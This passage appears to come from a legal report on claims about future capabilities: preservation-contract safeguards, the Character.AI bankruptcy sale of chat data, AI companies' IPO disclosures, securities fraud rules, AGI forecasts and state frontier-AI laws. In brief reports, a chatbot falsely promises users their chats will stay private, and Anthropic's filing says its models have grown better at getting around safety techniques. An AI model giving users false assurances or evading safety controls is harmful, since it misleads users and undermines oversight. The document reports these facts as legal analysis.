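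Cemetery care funds are the closest match to what storage needs. States commonly require cemeteries to put a share of each grave's price, often 10% or 15%, into a permanent fund and to spend only its income on upkeep. Of the four providers, only the Cryonics Institute is subject to such rules, so customers of the others depend mainly on their contracts and on general consumer and charity law.

A percentage rule would also work poorly for discounted sales. Fifteen percent of Nectome's list price is $37,500, well above Harms's estimate, but 15% of the card is $3,000, enough for only ten years of storage at $300 a year. A legislature writing a rule for this industry would do better to base the deposit on the cost of storage.

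### When the company fails

If a seller goes bankrupt before doing the work, federal law gives customers priority for only the first $3,800 of a deposit. The holder of a $20,000 card would rank with the ordinary creditors for the other $16,200. Those creditors should not be able to reach money held in a properly separate trust.

A preservation company also holds personal information. Nectome plans to record its clients' wishes about revival and cremation, and a company selling digital copies of the dead may hold decades of private messages. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company, shows how such records can end up for sale.

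Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company's chatbot assured users their conversations would stay private unless they gave permission. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the company's written privacy policy "ambiguous", with wording that suggested it could sell at least some chats. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a chatbot posing as a therapist had given a stronger assurance during a test by consumer groups, adding "That's a promise."

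The first public bid for the platform and its data was $10 million, from a company formed days earlier. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bid depended on a court order transferring the chats without asking users for consent again. Forty-two attorneys general objected and said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale.

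The same bidder won the auction in December with an offer of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of the offer was in cash and that a court hearing was still to come.

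States can win better terms for customers when a company is sold in bankruptcy. When the genetic testing company 23andMe was sold this way, customers kept the right to have their data permanently deleted, and the Utah Attorney General's Office cited this as one reason not to appeal. A dead client cannot ask for deletion, so a preservation contract needs to name someone who can, and to state whether a buyer of the company may use the client's records for anything except care and revival.

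### What to check before paying

- Refund: Find out when the buyer can cancel, how much comes back and where the money would come from. Nelson offered to repay most of what the Dostal children had spent, but in small monthly installments, and they refused.
- Transfer: Check whether the buyer can sell or bequeath the contract, and whether the company can reject the new holder. A transferable contract is worth little if the new holder cannot meet the conditions, such as access to medical aid in dying.
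- Separate trust: Ask for the signed trust document, the amount set aside for each client and the date it goes in. The trust should have its own trustees and bar the company from borrowing the money. A plan to create one later does not protect a payment made today.
- Successor: The contract should name an organization that has agreed in writing to take over the body, the fund and the records. It should also record what the client wants if nobody will, since some of Nectome's prospective clients would choose cremation over losing control of who holds them.
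- Family rights: Make sure that the will, the contract and the insurance policy agree, and tell the family what they say. Alcor froze a woman in 1990 whose will, discovered later, stated that she did not want this. Her husband fought to keep her frozen, but a court ordered her burial in 1994. In another dispute, which Hayden (2019), in *In Cryonics Lawsuit, Son Fights for Father’s Frozen Head*, describes, a son accused Alcor of wrongfully removing his father's head. The contract should therefore specify which parts of the body the provider may keep, and whether relatives can ever receive a bill.

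## What investors may be told about future AI

In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public, offering 980 million at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors, who could therefore have bought up to $16.3 billion worth.

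Investors in these companies pay largely for what they expect AI to do in later years. Securities law forbids companies to mislead them, but it also protects companies from liability for some predictions that turn out wrong. Consumer law has no equivalent protection.

### What an investor has to prove

The main fraud rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It forbids anyone, in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, to misstate a material fact or to leave out one whose absence makes a statement misleading. It applies to tweets as well as official filings.

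Suppose that the chief executive of a listed company says "We expect to build AGI by 2029" and the shares later collapse. An investor who sues under the rule must prove all of the following:

- The statement was false or misleading about something material.
- The speaker intended to deceive, or was reckless about the truth.
- The statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
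- The investor relied on it.
- The investor lost money.
- The deception caused the loss.

Reliance is often the easiest of these to prove when a share is widely traded. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that the market price reflects public statements, so an investor who relied on the price relied on the statements too. The company can try to rebut that presumption.

Intent is much harder to prove. Under a 1995 statute, investors must set out facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness, and they must normally do so before they can demand the company's internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court added that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. An AGI forecast nearly always has a good innocent explanation, because people who run AI companies are optimistic about the technology.

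Investors can also find it hard to prove what caused their loss. If the shares fell because a rival built AGI first, the forecast may not have caused the fall, even if it was dishonest.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue for a pure omission under SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. That provision therefore doesn't require a company that never mentions AGI to publish its private timeline. But if the company has told investors to expect AGI by 2029, it may have to add that its head of research expects it in 2040.

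The SEC has less to prove than shareholders do. It doesn't have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and under parts of another antifraud provision, Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, it can win by showing negligence.

### The safe harbor for predictions

Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Companies had complained that shareholders sued whenever a forecast failed, and Congress wanted them to keep publishing forecasts.

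The company can use the safe harbor in either of two main ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make the result different. If it has no such warnings, it still wins unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Recklessness is not enough. (The statute also protects immaterial forecasts, but a forecast of AGI from an AI developer would rarely be immaterial.)

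A warning that "actual results may differ" would give little legal protection to an executive who promised AGI by 2029. A much better warning would be "We have not secured the electricity for our next two models, and our last model improved less than we expected." An executive on an earnings call can give such warnings by referring listeners to a written document that contains them.

Because the two routes are alternatives, several appeals courts have held that meaningful warnings protect a company even if its executives knew the forecast was false. Courts have limited this protection by refusing to treat a warning as meaningful when it presents a problem that has already occurred as a mere possibility.

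The safe harbor also has large gaps.

- It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can challenge a forecast that shareholders cannot.
- It excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public.
- It covers only companies that already report to the SEC, which leaves out most start-ups.
- It does not protect statements of present fact, even in the same sentence as a forecast. If the executive says "Our system already does the work of our best researchers, and we expect AGI by 2029", only the second half can qualify.

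In 2024 the SEC also made the safe harbor unavailable to SPACs, which are listed shell companies. Many companies had gone public by merging with a SPAC and had argued that the safe harbor applied because the merger was not an IPO.

The safe harbor excludes many of the settings in which an AI developer raises money. Anthropic did not have it as a private company or for its IPO. Now that its shares trade, Anthropic can use the safe harbor for a forecast on an ordinary earnings call.

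### Warnings and opinions outside the safe harbor

A company without the safe harbor can rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine that judges developed. Under this doctrine, a forecast does not mislead a reasonable investor if it comes with specific warnings that make the risk plain.

The classic case concerned Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus for the casino's bonds, the issuer said it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but the casino did not. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected the bondholders' claim because the prospectus also contained detailed warnings, including that the casino had no operating history. The court said that vague, generic warnings would not have been enough.

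The "bespeaks caution" doctrine does not protect a company that warns of a future risk while hiding a present fact. In a 1996 case, a New York judge compared this to warning a hiking companion about a possible ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. If a developer's latest model has already failed the tests on which its 2029 forecast depends, a warning that "future models may not meet our expectations" will not protect the developer.

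A company may also argue that its forecast was only an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

But the Court left investors three ways to attack an opinion. The speaker may not hold it. The opinion may contain a false statement of fact, as in "We believe we will reach AGI by 2029 because our system passed every test" when the system failed some. Or the speaker may have left out facts about how they formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

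The third route matters most for claims about AGI. An investor who reads "We believe we will build AGI by 2029" would probably assume that the company had consulted its researchers and had some method for choosing the year. If the chief executive picked the year without either, the sentence could mislead even if the executive believes it. But the Court also said that investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion, so one researcher's dissenting email would seldom be enough to make the statement misleading.

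The *Omnicare* standard is close to the FTC's rule that an advertiser implies it has a reasonable basis for an objective claim, but it puts less of a burden on the company. An investor has to identify particular facts the company left out, while the FTC can ask the advertiser for its evidence.

### Why a prospectus carries more risk than an interview

A company that sells shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC, which includes the prospectus. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes the company liable for a material misstatement in the registration statement, even an innocent one. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. Investors generally don't have to prove intent or reliance, but they must trace their shares to the offering.

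Someone who bought at Anthropic's offer price of $83 and sued when the shares were worth $50 could claim up to $33 a share. The company could reduce that amount by proving that something other than the misstatement caused part of the fall.

An investor must also sue within a year of discovering the misstatement and no later than three years after the public offering. For Anthropic's IPO the final deadline falls in November 2029, so if the prospectus had forecast AGI for 2030, investors would have to sue before knowing whether the forecast was right. Rule 10b-5 allows up to five years from the violation.

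### What the SEC has changed and proposed

The SEC has taken several steps since 2025 to ease the burden on companies. These steps concern who can sue and where a forecast appears more than what makes a forecast misleading.

In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it would no longer delay a company's registration because the company requires shareholders to settle claims in private arbitration. Such a clause could prevent class actions. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, changed its law that year in a way that seems to rule these clauses out. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so its shareholders would have to check its governing documents for one.

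In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins suggested a new safe harbor for listed companies that fail to report how highly publicized events affect their business (Corso, 2026, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*). It might protect a software company that didn't report how a rival's famous AI model affected its business, but it seems unlikely to help a company that made a bad forecast of its own.

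On May 19 the SEC proposed letting nearly every listed company use a short registration form to sell more shares. Comments are due by July 27, according to the law firm Cooley (Dunshee, 2026). The proposal would also stop states from requiring their own registration of these sales, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says states could still prosecute fraud.

A week later, Atkins said he would welcome changes to the "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what a company may say while it prepares to go public (Insurance Journal, *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs*, 2026). If executives at AI developers could talk more freely before an IPO, investors would hear more predictions in interviews, where Section 11 doesn't apply.

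Congress wrote the IPO exclusion into the statute but also let the SEC grant further exemptions by rule, so a company about to publish a forecast should check the SEC's current rules as well as the statute.

### The SEC's cases on AI claims

The best-known cases, much like the FTC's, concern what a company's AI could do at the time. The facts in the table are the government's allegations.

| Case | What investors or clients heard | What was happening | Result |
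|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' own data to predict which companies would do well | It had not used the data that way | Settled for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI forecasts | It could not support these claims | Settled for $175,000 |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its own AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | It first used another company's technology, and its own version needed human help with most orders | Settled, with no fine |
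| Albert Saniger, founder of Nate, 2025 | The Nate app could complete online purchases without human help | Contract workers abroad completed them by hand | Criminal and SEC charges |

Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, so the SEC used the law that protects advisers' clients, which did not require it to prove intent. Presto was a listed company, and the SEC considered its poor finances and cooperation when deciding not to fine the company.

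The Nate case is the most serious. According to federal prosecutors in New York, Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors while the app's automation rate was effectively zero. They say he restricted access to the internal figures and told employees the rate was a trade secret. Investors could not have discovered this by trying the app, because purchases went through whether or not they were automated. Each of the two criminal counts carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. An indictment is only an accusation, so anyone citing the case will need to check whether the court has since ruled.

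Saniger was charged even though his company never went public and his investors were venture capitalists, who are supposed to be able to look after themselves. He would have been much safer telling them that people were completing the purchases and that he expected software to replace those people within two years, provided he believed the forecast and had some basis for the date.

### Shareholder suits over predictions

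Shareholders have been suing over AI more often. Cornerstone Research and Stanford Law School counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Fleischaker's survey reports several more in 2026. These are counts of complaints, and many securities class actions are dismissed.

The shareholder suit against Tesla and Musk over self-driving shows how hard it is to win a case based on a forecast. A federal judge in California dismissed it in 2024, partly because many of the statements concerned Tesla's plans and the shareholders had not shown that Musk knew the statements were false. An appeal also failed. But another judge in the same district court let LoSavio's consumer suit over Musk's forecast of a cross-country drive go ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the two suits challenged different statements, but the shareholders had to deal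 with the safe harbor and the strict rules on alleging intent, while LoSavio could also rely on consumer statutes.

Shareholders sued Upstart, which uses AI to judge whether borrowers will repay, for telling investors that its model was better than traditional credit scoring. They said the model performed badly when the economy changed. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the claims about Upstart's vague praise of its model but allowed those about the model's specific advantages to continue.

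Investors cared about Upstart's model because of how future loans would perform, so the company's claims about it implied a prediction. But Upstart had described the model's abilities in the present tense, and shareholders could compare that description with how the model worked.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026, and then amended it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. The company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, the day before the registration took effect. Section 11 applies to the text as it stood when the registration took effect. Most commentary, like the examples below, quotes the October version, so a challenger would need to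 check that the quoted words remained in the effective version.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A cemetery license has no such notice, so buyers may read too much into it.

The most important claim about a future capability in Anthropic's S-1 filing is probably about using AI to do the research that produces better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, calls this "closing the loop", describes it as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

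Part of this claim concerns the present. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and reports that they do more and more of the company's research. The company's records could prove or disprove both statements today. Whether the loop will close, and whether this will make shareholders money, are predictions.

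| Statement | Kind | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" | Present fact | None if it is false |
| Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Prediction, given as a warning | Bespeaks caution, unless it hides harm that has already happened |
| Anthropic may not notice "a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards | Prediction that implies a fact about its monitoring | Bespeaks caution for the prediction only |
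| "We can create an age of miracles" | Opinion, close to puffery | *Omnicare*, if the speaker believes it |
| SpaceX has a potential AI market of $26.5 trillion | Opinion based on an estimate | *Omnicare*, if SpaceX is honest about how it reached the figure |
| AI data centers in space may not be commercially viable | Prediction, given as a warning | Bespeaks caution |

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours to read. Their length doesn't make them effective, because a court would look for the specific warning that matches the failed prediction.

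Commentators disagree about how frank the warnings are. Mills calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misaligned AI as an ordinary business problem. Both can be right. Hardly any other company tells investors that its product might endanger humanity, but Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who reads only that AI "could" pose such a risk might assume a much lower probability.

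A lawyer for Anthropic might answer that this misled nobody, since Amodei gave the estimate in public. That is a good answer because, in a suit over the share price, courts generally assume that the market already knows what an executive has said openly.

A company takes a greater legal risk when it warns that something "could" or "may" happen after it already has. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let investors sue Facebook, which had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business when Cambridge Analytica had already misused that data. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without deciding it.

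Anthropic avoided this mistake in at least two places. According to Nolan, it tells investors that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that its own models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. It is less definite in a warning quoted by Carpenter (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, which says a flaw in current models "could propagate into the next versions". Anthropic would find it hard to defend the word "could" if it had already found such a flaw spreading from one model to the next, and the flaw was serious enough to matter to investors.

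Amodei was more optimistic in the video that Anthropic showed to prospective investors. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles." The video is not part of the registration statement, but another section of the Securities Act, 12(a)(2), covers misleading sales material for a public offering. An investor would still have little chance of winning a suit over that sentence, because Amodei gave no date or measurable result, made the outcome conditional and also spoke about managing risks.

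The company has also committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, according to Rijo, which is about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments are decent evidence that its executives believe in rapid progress, but no evidence that they are right. They also make the executives' forecasts more material, because the company will still have to pay if progress slows.

### What SpaceX told investors

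The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that SpaceX made public on May 20 has a section headed as a cautionary statement on forward-looking statements. Such sections are common in IPO filings, and they can mislead readers into thinking that the 1995 safe harbor applies. In an IPO, they can only support the bespeaks caution defense.

SpaceX told investors that its potential AI market was worth $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total for all its businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The unit that contains xAI and the social network X took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). At that rate, the unit's yearly revenue would be about one eight-thousandth of the AI market SpaceX described.

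The gap doesn't make the estimate false, because an estimate of a market's size is not a forecast of one company's sales. But publishing the figure implies that somebody worked it out by a sensible method. Under *Omnicare*, an investor could challenge the estimate by showing that SpaceX had left out something important about the method. As a hypothetical example, SpaceX might not have disclosed that it counted every office worker's wages as potential AI spending.

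Musk's remarks about data centers in space are a better test of how warnings work. In January 2026 he called building them "a no-brainer" and said space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two to three years. In a filing that became known in April, SpaceX warned that the data centers might not be commercially viable, according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

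In consumer law, a seller often can't avoid liability for a bold headline claim by contradicting it in small print. Investors get less protection on this point, because courts expect a reasonable investor to read the prospectus as a whole. SpaceX could therefore argue that its warning corrected Musk's optimism for anyone who bought in the IPO. That defense would fail if Musk had known in January of a technical result that made his timetable impossible, and neither he nor the company had disclosed it.

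OpenAI may go public next. It submitted a confidential S-1 in June 2026 without deciding when to go public, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, so investors will be able to compare any AGI forecast in its public filing with that definition.

### The same sentence in a private round and on a subscription page

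Suppose a private AI developer tells everyone, "We expect to build AGI by 2029." A wealthy investor hears this in a meeting and invests $5 million, while a student reads it on the company's website and pays $20 a month for a chatbot.

The investor has bought a security, so Rule 10b-5 applies. The student has to rely on consumer law, having bought a service to use rather than a share in anyone's profits.

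| | Investor in a private round | Buyer of a $20 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Rule 10b-5, state securities law and the investment contract | FTC Act and state consumer law |
| Must someone prove intent? | Yes, or recklessness, in a private suit under Rule 10b-5 | Usually not |
| Must the buyer have relied on the sentence? | Yes, and the investor must prove it individually | Not in an FTC case; in private suits it depends on the state |
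| Does the 1995 safe harbor protect the company? | No, because it does not report to the SEC | No |
| What could the buyer recover? | Up to millions of dollars, if the company still has money | Perhaps some months' fees |

The law gives wealthy investors less help in advance, on the theory that they can protect themselves. A company can raise money privately without a registered prospectus if it sells mainly to "accredited" investors, who include people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. These investors can question the researchers, ask for test results and insist on promises in the contract. A court may hold it against investors who could have done this and didn't.

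Wealth is a poor measure of expertise, though. A retired dentist with $2 million in savings can qualify without knowing how anyone trains an AI model. The dentist may find the forecast as hard to judge as the student does, and can lose far more money.

The student doesn't have to show what the company's executives were thinking. But the chatbot worked on the day of purchase, so the company will say the student got what the $20 paid for. The student would have to argue that the forecast was part of the sale, which is plausible if the page said "Subscribe now and get AGI first" and much less so if the forecast appeared only in an interview. With only $240 a year at stake, a realistic challenge would have to come from a class action, a state attorney general or the FTC.

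## Statements by AI developers about AGI dates and dangerous capabilities

Most AGI forecasts reach the public through blogs, interviews and conference talks, where the speaker may not mention a product or shares. A regulator has to show that such a forecast helped to sell something before asking for the evidence behind it.

### Four forecasts

In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on his blog that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might join the workforce that year and change how much companies produce. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gave the forecast partial credit. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

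Google DeepMind said in an April 2025 paper that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned in a joint letter of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*.

| Forecast | Audience | Was anything on sale? | Definition of AGI | Present facts it implied |
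|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents in the workforce in 2025 | Anyone who reads the blog, including customers | Later that month OpenAI launched an agent for subscribers paying $200 a month | None needed for the forecast about agents | OpenAI had agents that could nearly do useful office work |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Foreign policy experts, then the press | Nothing at the event, but Anthropic had just released a coding tool | None needed, but "code" could mean all the world's or one company's | Anthropic had figures on how much code AI was writing and how fast the share was growing |
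| DeepMind: AGI plausible by 2030 | Researchers and policymakers | No | Matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | DeepMind knew of nothing that ruled out 2030 |
| Joint letter: limited time before widespread AI cyberattacks | Governments | Nothing in the letter, though some signatories sell security products | None needed | Current models were close to making such attacks easy |

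Altman's forecast comes closest to a sales claim because the agent went on sale so soon afterwards, but he said only that it "may" happen. A challenger would have a stronger case against another sentence in the same post, in which Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. That claim is about what the company knew in January 2025, so its researchers' emails and memos from that month could support or contradict it.

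Amodei's forecast would be hard to test because it doesn't specify whose code it covers. AI writes far more of the code at an AI company than at a bank, so the forecast could be right about one and wrong about the other. Anthropic was more precise in a submission to the White House that March. It avoided the term AGI and forecast that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. People can still disagree about whether a system meets that definition.

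A company can also turn a statement into advertising after someone makes it. If OpenAI's marketing staff had put Altman's prediction at the top of the page where people bought the agent, OpenAI would have needed a reasonable basis for the prediction.

### When the First Amendment protects a forecast

The First Amendment gives speech about public affairs much stronger protection than it gives advertising. A newspaper columnist who writes "AGI will arrive by 2029" needs no evidence. But the Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection, so the FTC can act against an advertiser whose claim merely lacked support.

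Speech outside advertising can still be fraud. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the US Supreme Court let a state sue professional fundraisers for fraud, even though the First Amendment fully protects charitable appeals, because the state had to prove that the fundraisers had knowingly lied to donors. A chief executive whose AGI forecast counted as fully protected speech could therefore face a fraud case if an email showed that they didn't believe the forecast, but not merely because they had little evidence for the date.

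A great deal depends, then, on whether a forecast counts as commercial speech. Speech that only proposes a sale is the clearest example, and courts weigh several features when the case is less clear. In *Bolger v. Youngs* (1983), a condom maker had mailed out pamphlets about venereal disease. The Supreme Court treated them as commercial because the company conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to its products and it had a financial motive. None of these facts would have been enough on its own, and the pamphlets were commercial even though they discussed a public issue.

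California's Supreme Court went further in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). After critics accused Nike's suppliers of mistreating workers, the company defended itself in press releases and letters to universities. The court held that these could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual statements about its own business to an audience that included its customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike settled.

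Under the *Kasky* approach, Altman's remark about knowing how to build AGI is open to legal challenge because it is a seller's factual statement about its own business. The prediction about agents is safer because it is partly a view about the whole economy. DeepMind's paper is safer still. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a drug company's suit over a scientific article's conclusions on a question that scientists still disputed. The joint letter is perhaps the best protected of the four, since the First Amendment also covers petitions to the government.

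OpenAI would surely argue that everything its chief executive writes about AGI contributes to public debate. The argument is reasonable for forecasts, which legislators and voters have good reason to want to hear. It's weaker for statements about what OpenAI has in its laboratory, which outsiders can't check and customers may well rely on.

### Bold forecasts and lucky ones

Recent experience makes it risky for a challenger to argue that a forecast was so extreme that nobody could have believed it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too low, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what those leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

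The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy". A regulator relying on majority expert opinion would have condemned Schmidt's forecast, which proved far more accurate than the experts' own.

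Company leaders score worse on other scorecards. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 12 predictions it follows and marked four of those five as missed, including Altman's on agents and Amodei's on code. This conflicts with Todd's finding less than it seems to, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and grades each against its deadline. A forecast that comes true three months late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

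Forecasters underestimated AI progress on some benchmarks but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey answers with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

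This record does not protect a company that had no grounds for its claim. Under the *Pfizer* rule, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a claim at the time it makes it. Suppose two companies advertised in mid-2025 that their models would solve a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2026. One had a year of test results and a memo in which its researchers explained the date, while the other had copied the date from its rival's press release. Even if both models solved the problem on time, the second company would have lacked a reasonable basis when it advertised.

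A forecast can also be wrong but well supported. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, made dozens of specific predictions and gave reasons for them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of those forecasters, calculated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. A developer that kept this sort of record would be hard to accuse of deception, even if its predicted date for AGI turned out to be a few years early.

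### What a benchmark score can support

A benchmark is a standard test of AI systems. It is often the best evidence a company has for a claim about what a system can do today, provided the claim stays close to what the test measured.

According to Todd, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. That score would support an advertisement saying that a model can solve extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. It would not by itself support the claim that a model "does the work of a research mathematician", because the test does not measure whether a model can choose a question worth answering or write a proof that other people can follow. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new insights. The gap proved to be small, but a company could know that only from the open problems its models later solved.

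Average success rates can also make a product seem more reliable than it is. The research group METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they did so in April. A customer who read "does three hours of expert work" might not realize that the model fails at one in five tasks of that length. If a project requires five such tasks to succeed, the chance of finishing it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, assuming failures are independent and nobody corrects mistakes along the way.

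Anyone checking a score should also ask:

- Did the company test the version that customers get, with the same settings and tools?
- How many attempts did the model have at each question, and what did they cost?
- Could the questions or answers have been in its training data?
- Does the test resemble the customer's work?

A company that claims to have built AGI on OpenAI's definition would need results from a wide range of real jobs. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and no single exam covers that. Todd notes that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 and had not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. This doesn't prove that AI can't do the work, since businesses are slow to adopt new tools.

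Passing a hacking test shows that a model can hack at that level, but a model that fails might still pass with a better prompt or better tools. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore only modest support for a statement that the model is safe.

### California's and New York's rules on statements about danger

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

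New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Hochul and legislative leaders had agreed to replace much of the bill with language modeled on California's law, so a lawyer should work from the amended text, though the June 2025 version is still useful for comparison.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models, or about how it manages that risk; for large developers, also about following their own safety framework | In the June 2025 bill, knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the required safety documents |
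| Good-faith exception | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | None in the June 2025 bill, but "knowingly" excused honest mistakes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

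California's exception covers only a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". It therefore doesn't protect a chief executive who sincerely says "our models cannot escape our control" but has no grounds for saying so. This standard is close to the FTC's requirement of a reasonable basis. New York's June wording would have exempted the same executive.

The California law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false statement that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would usually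 fall outside this definition.

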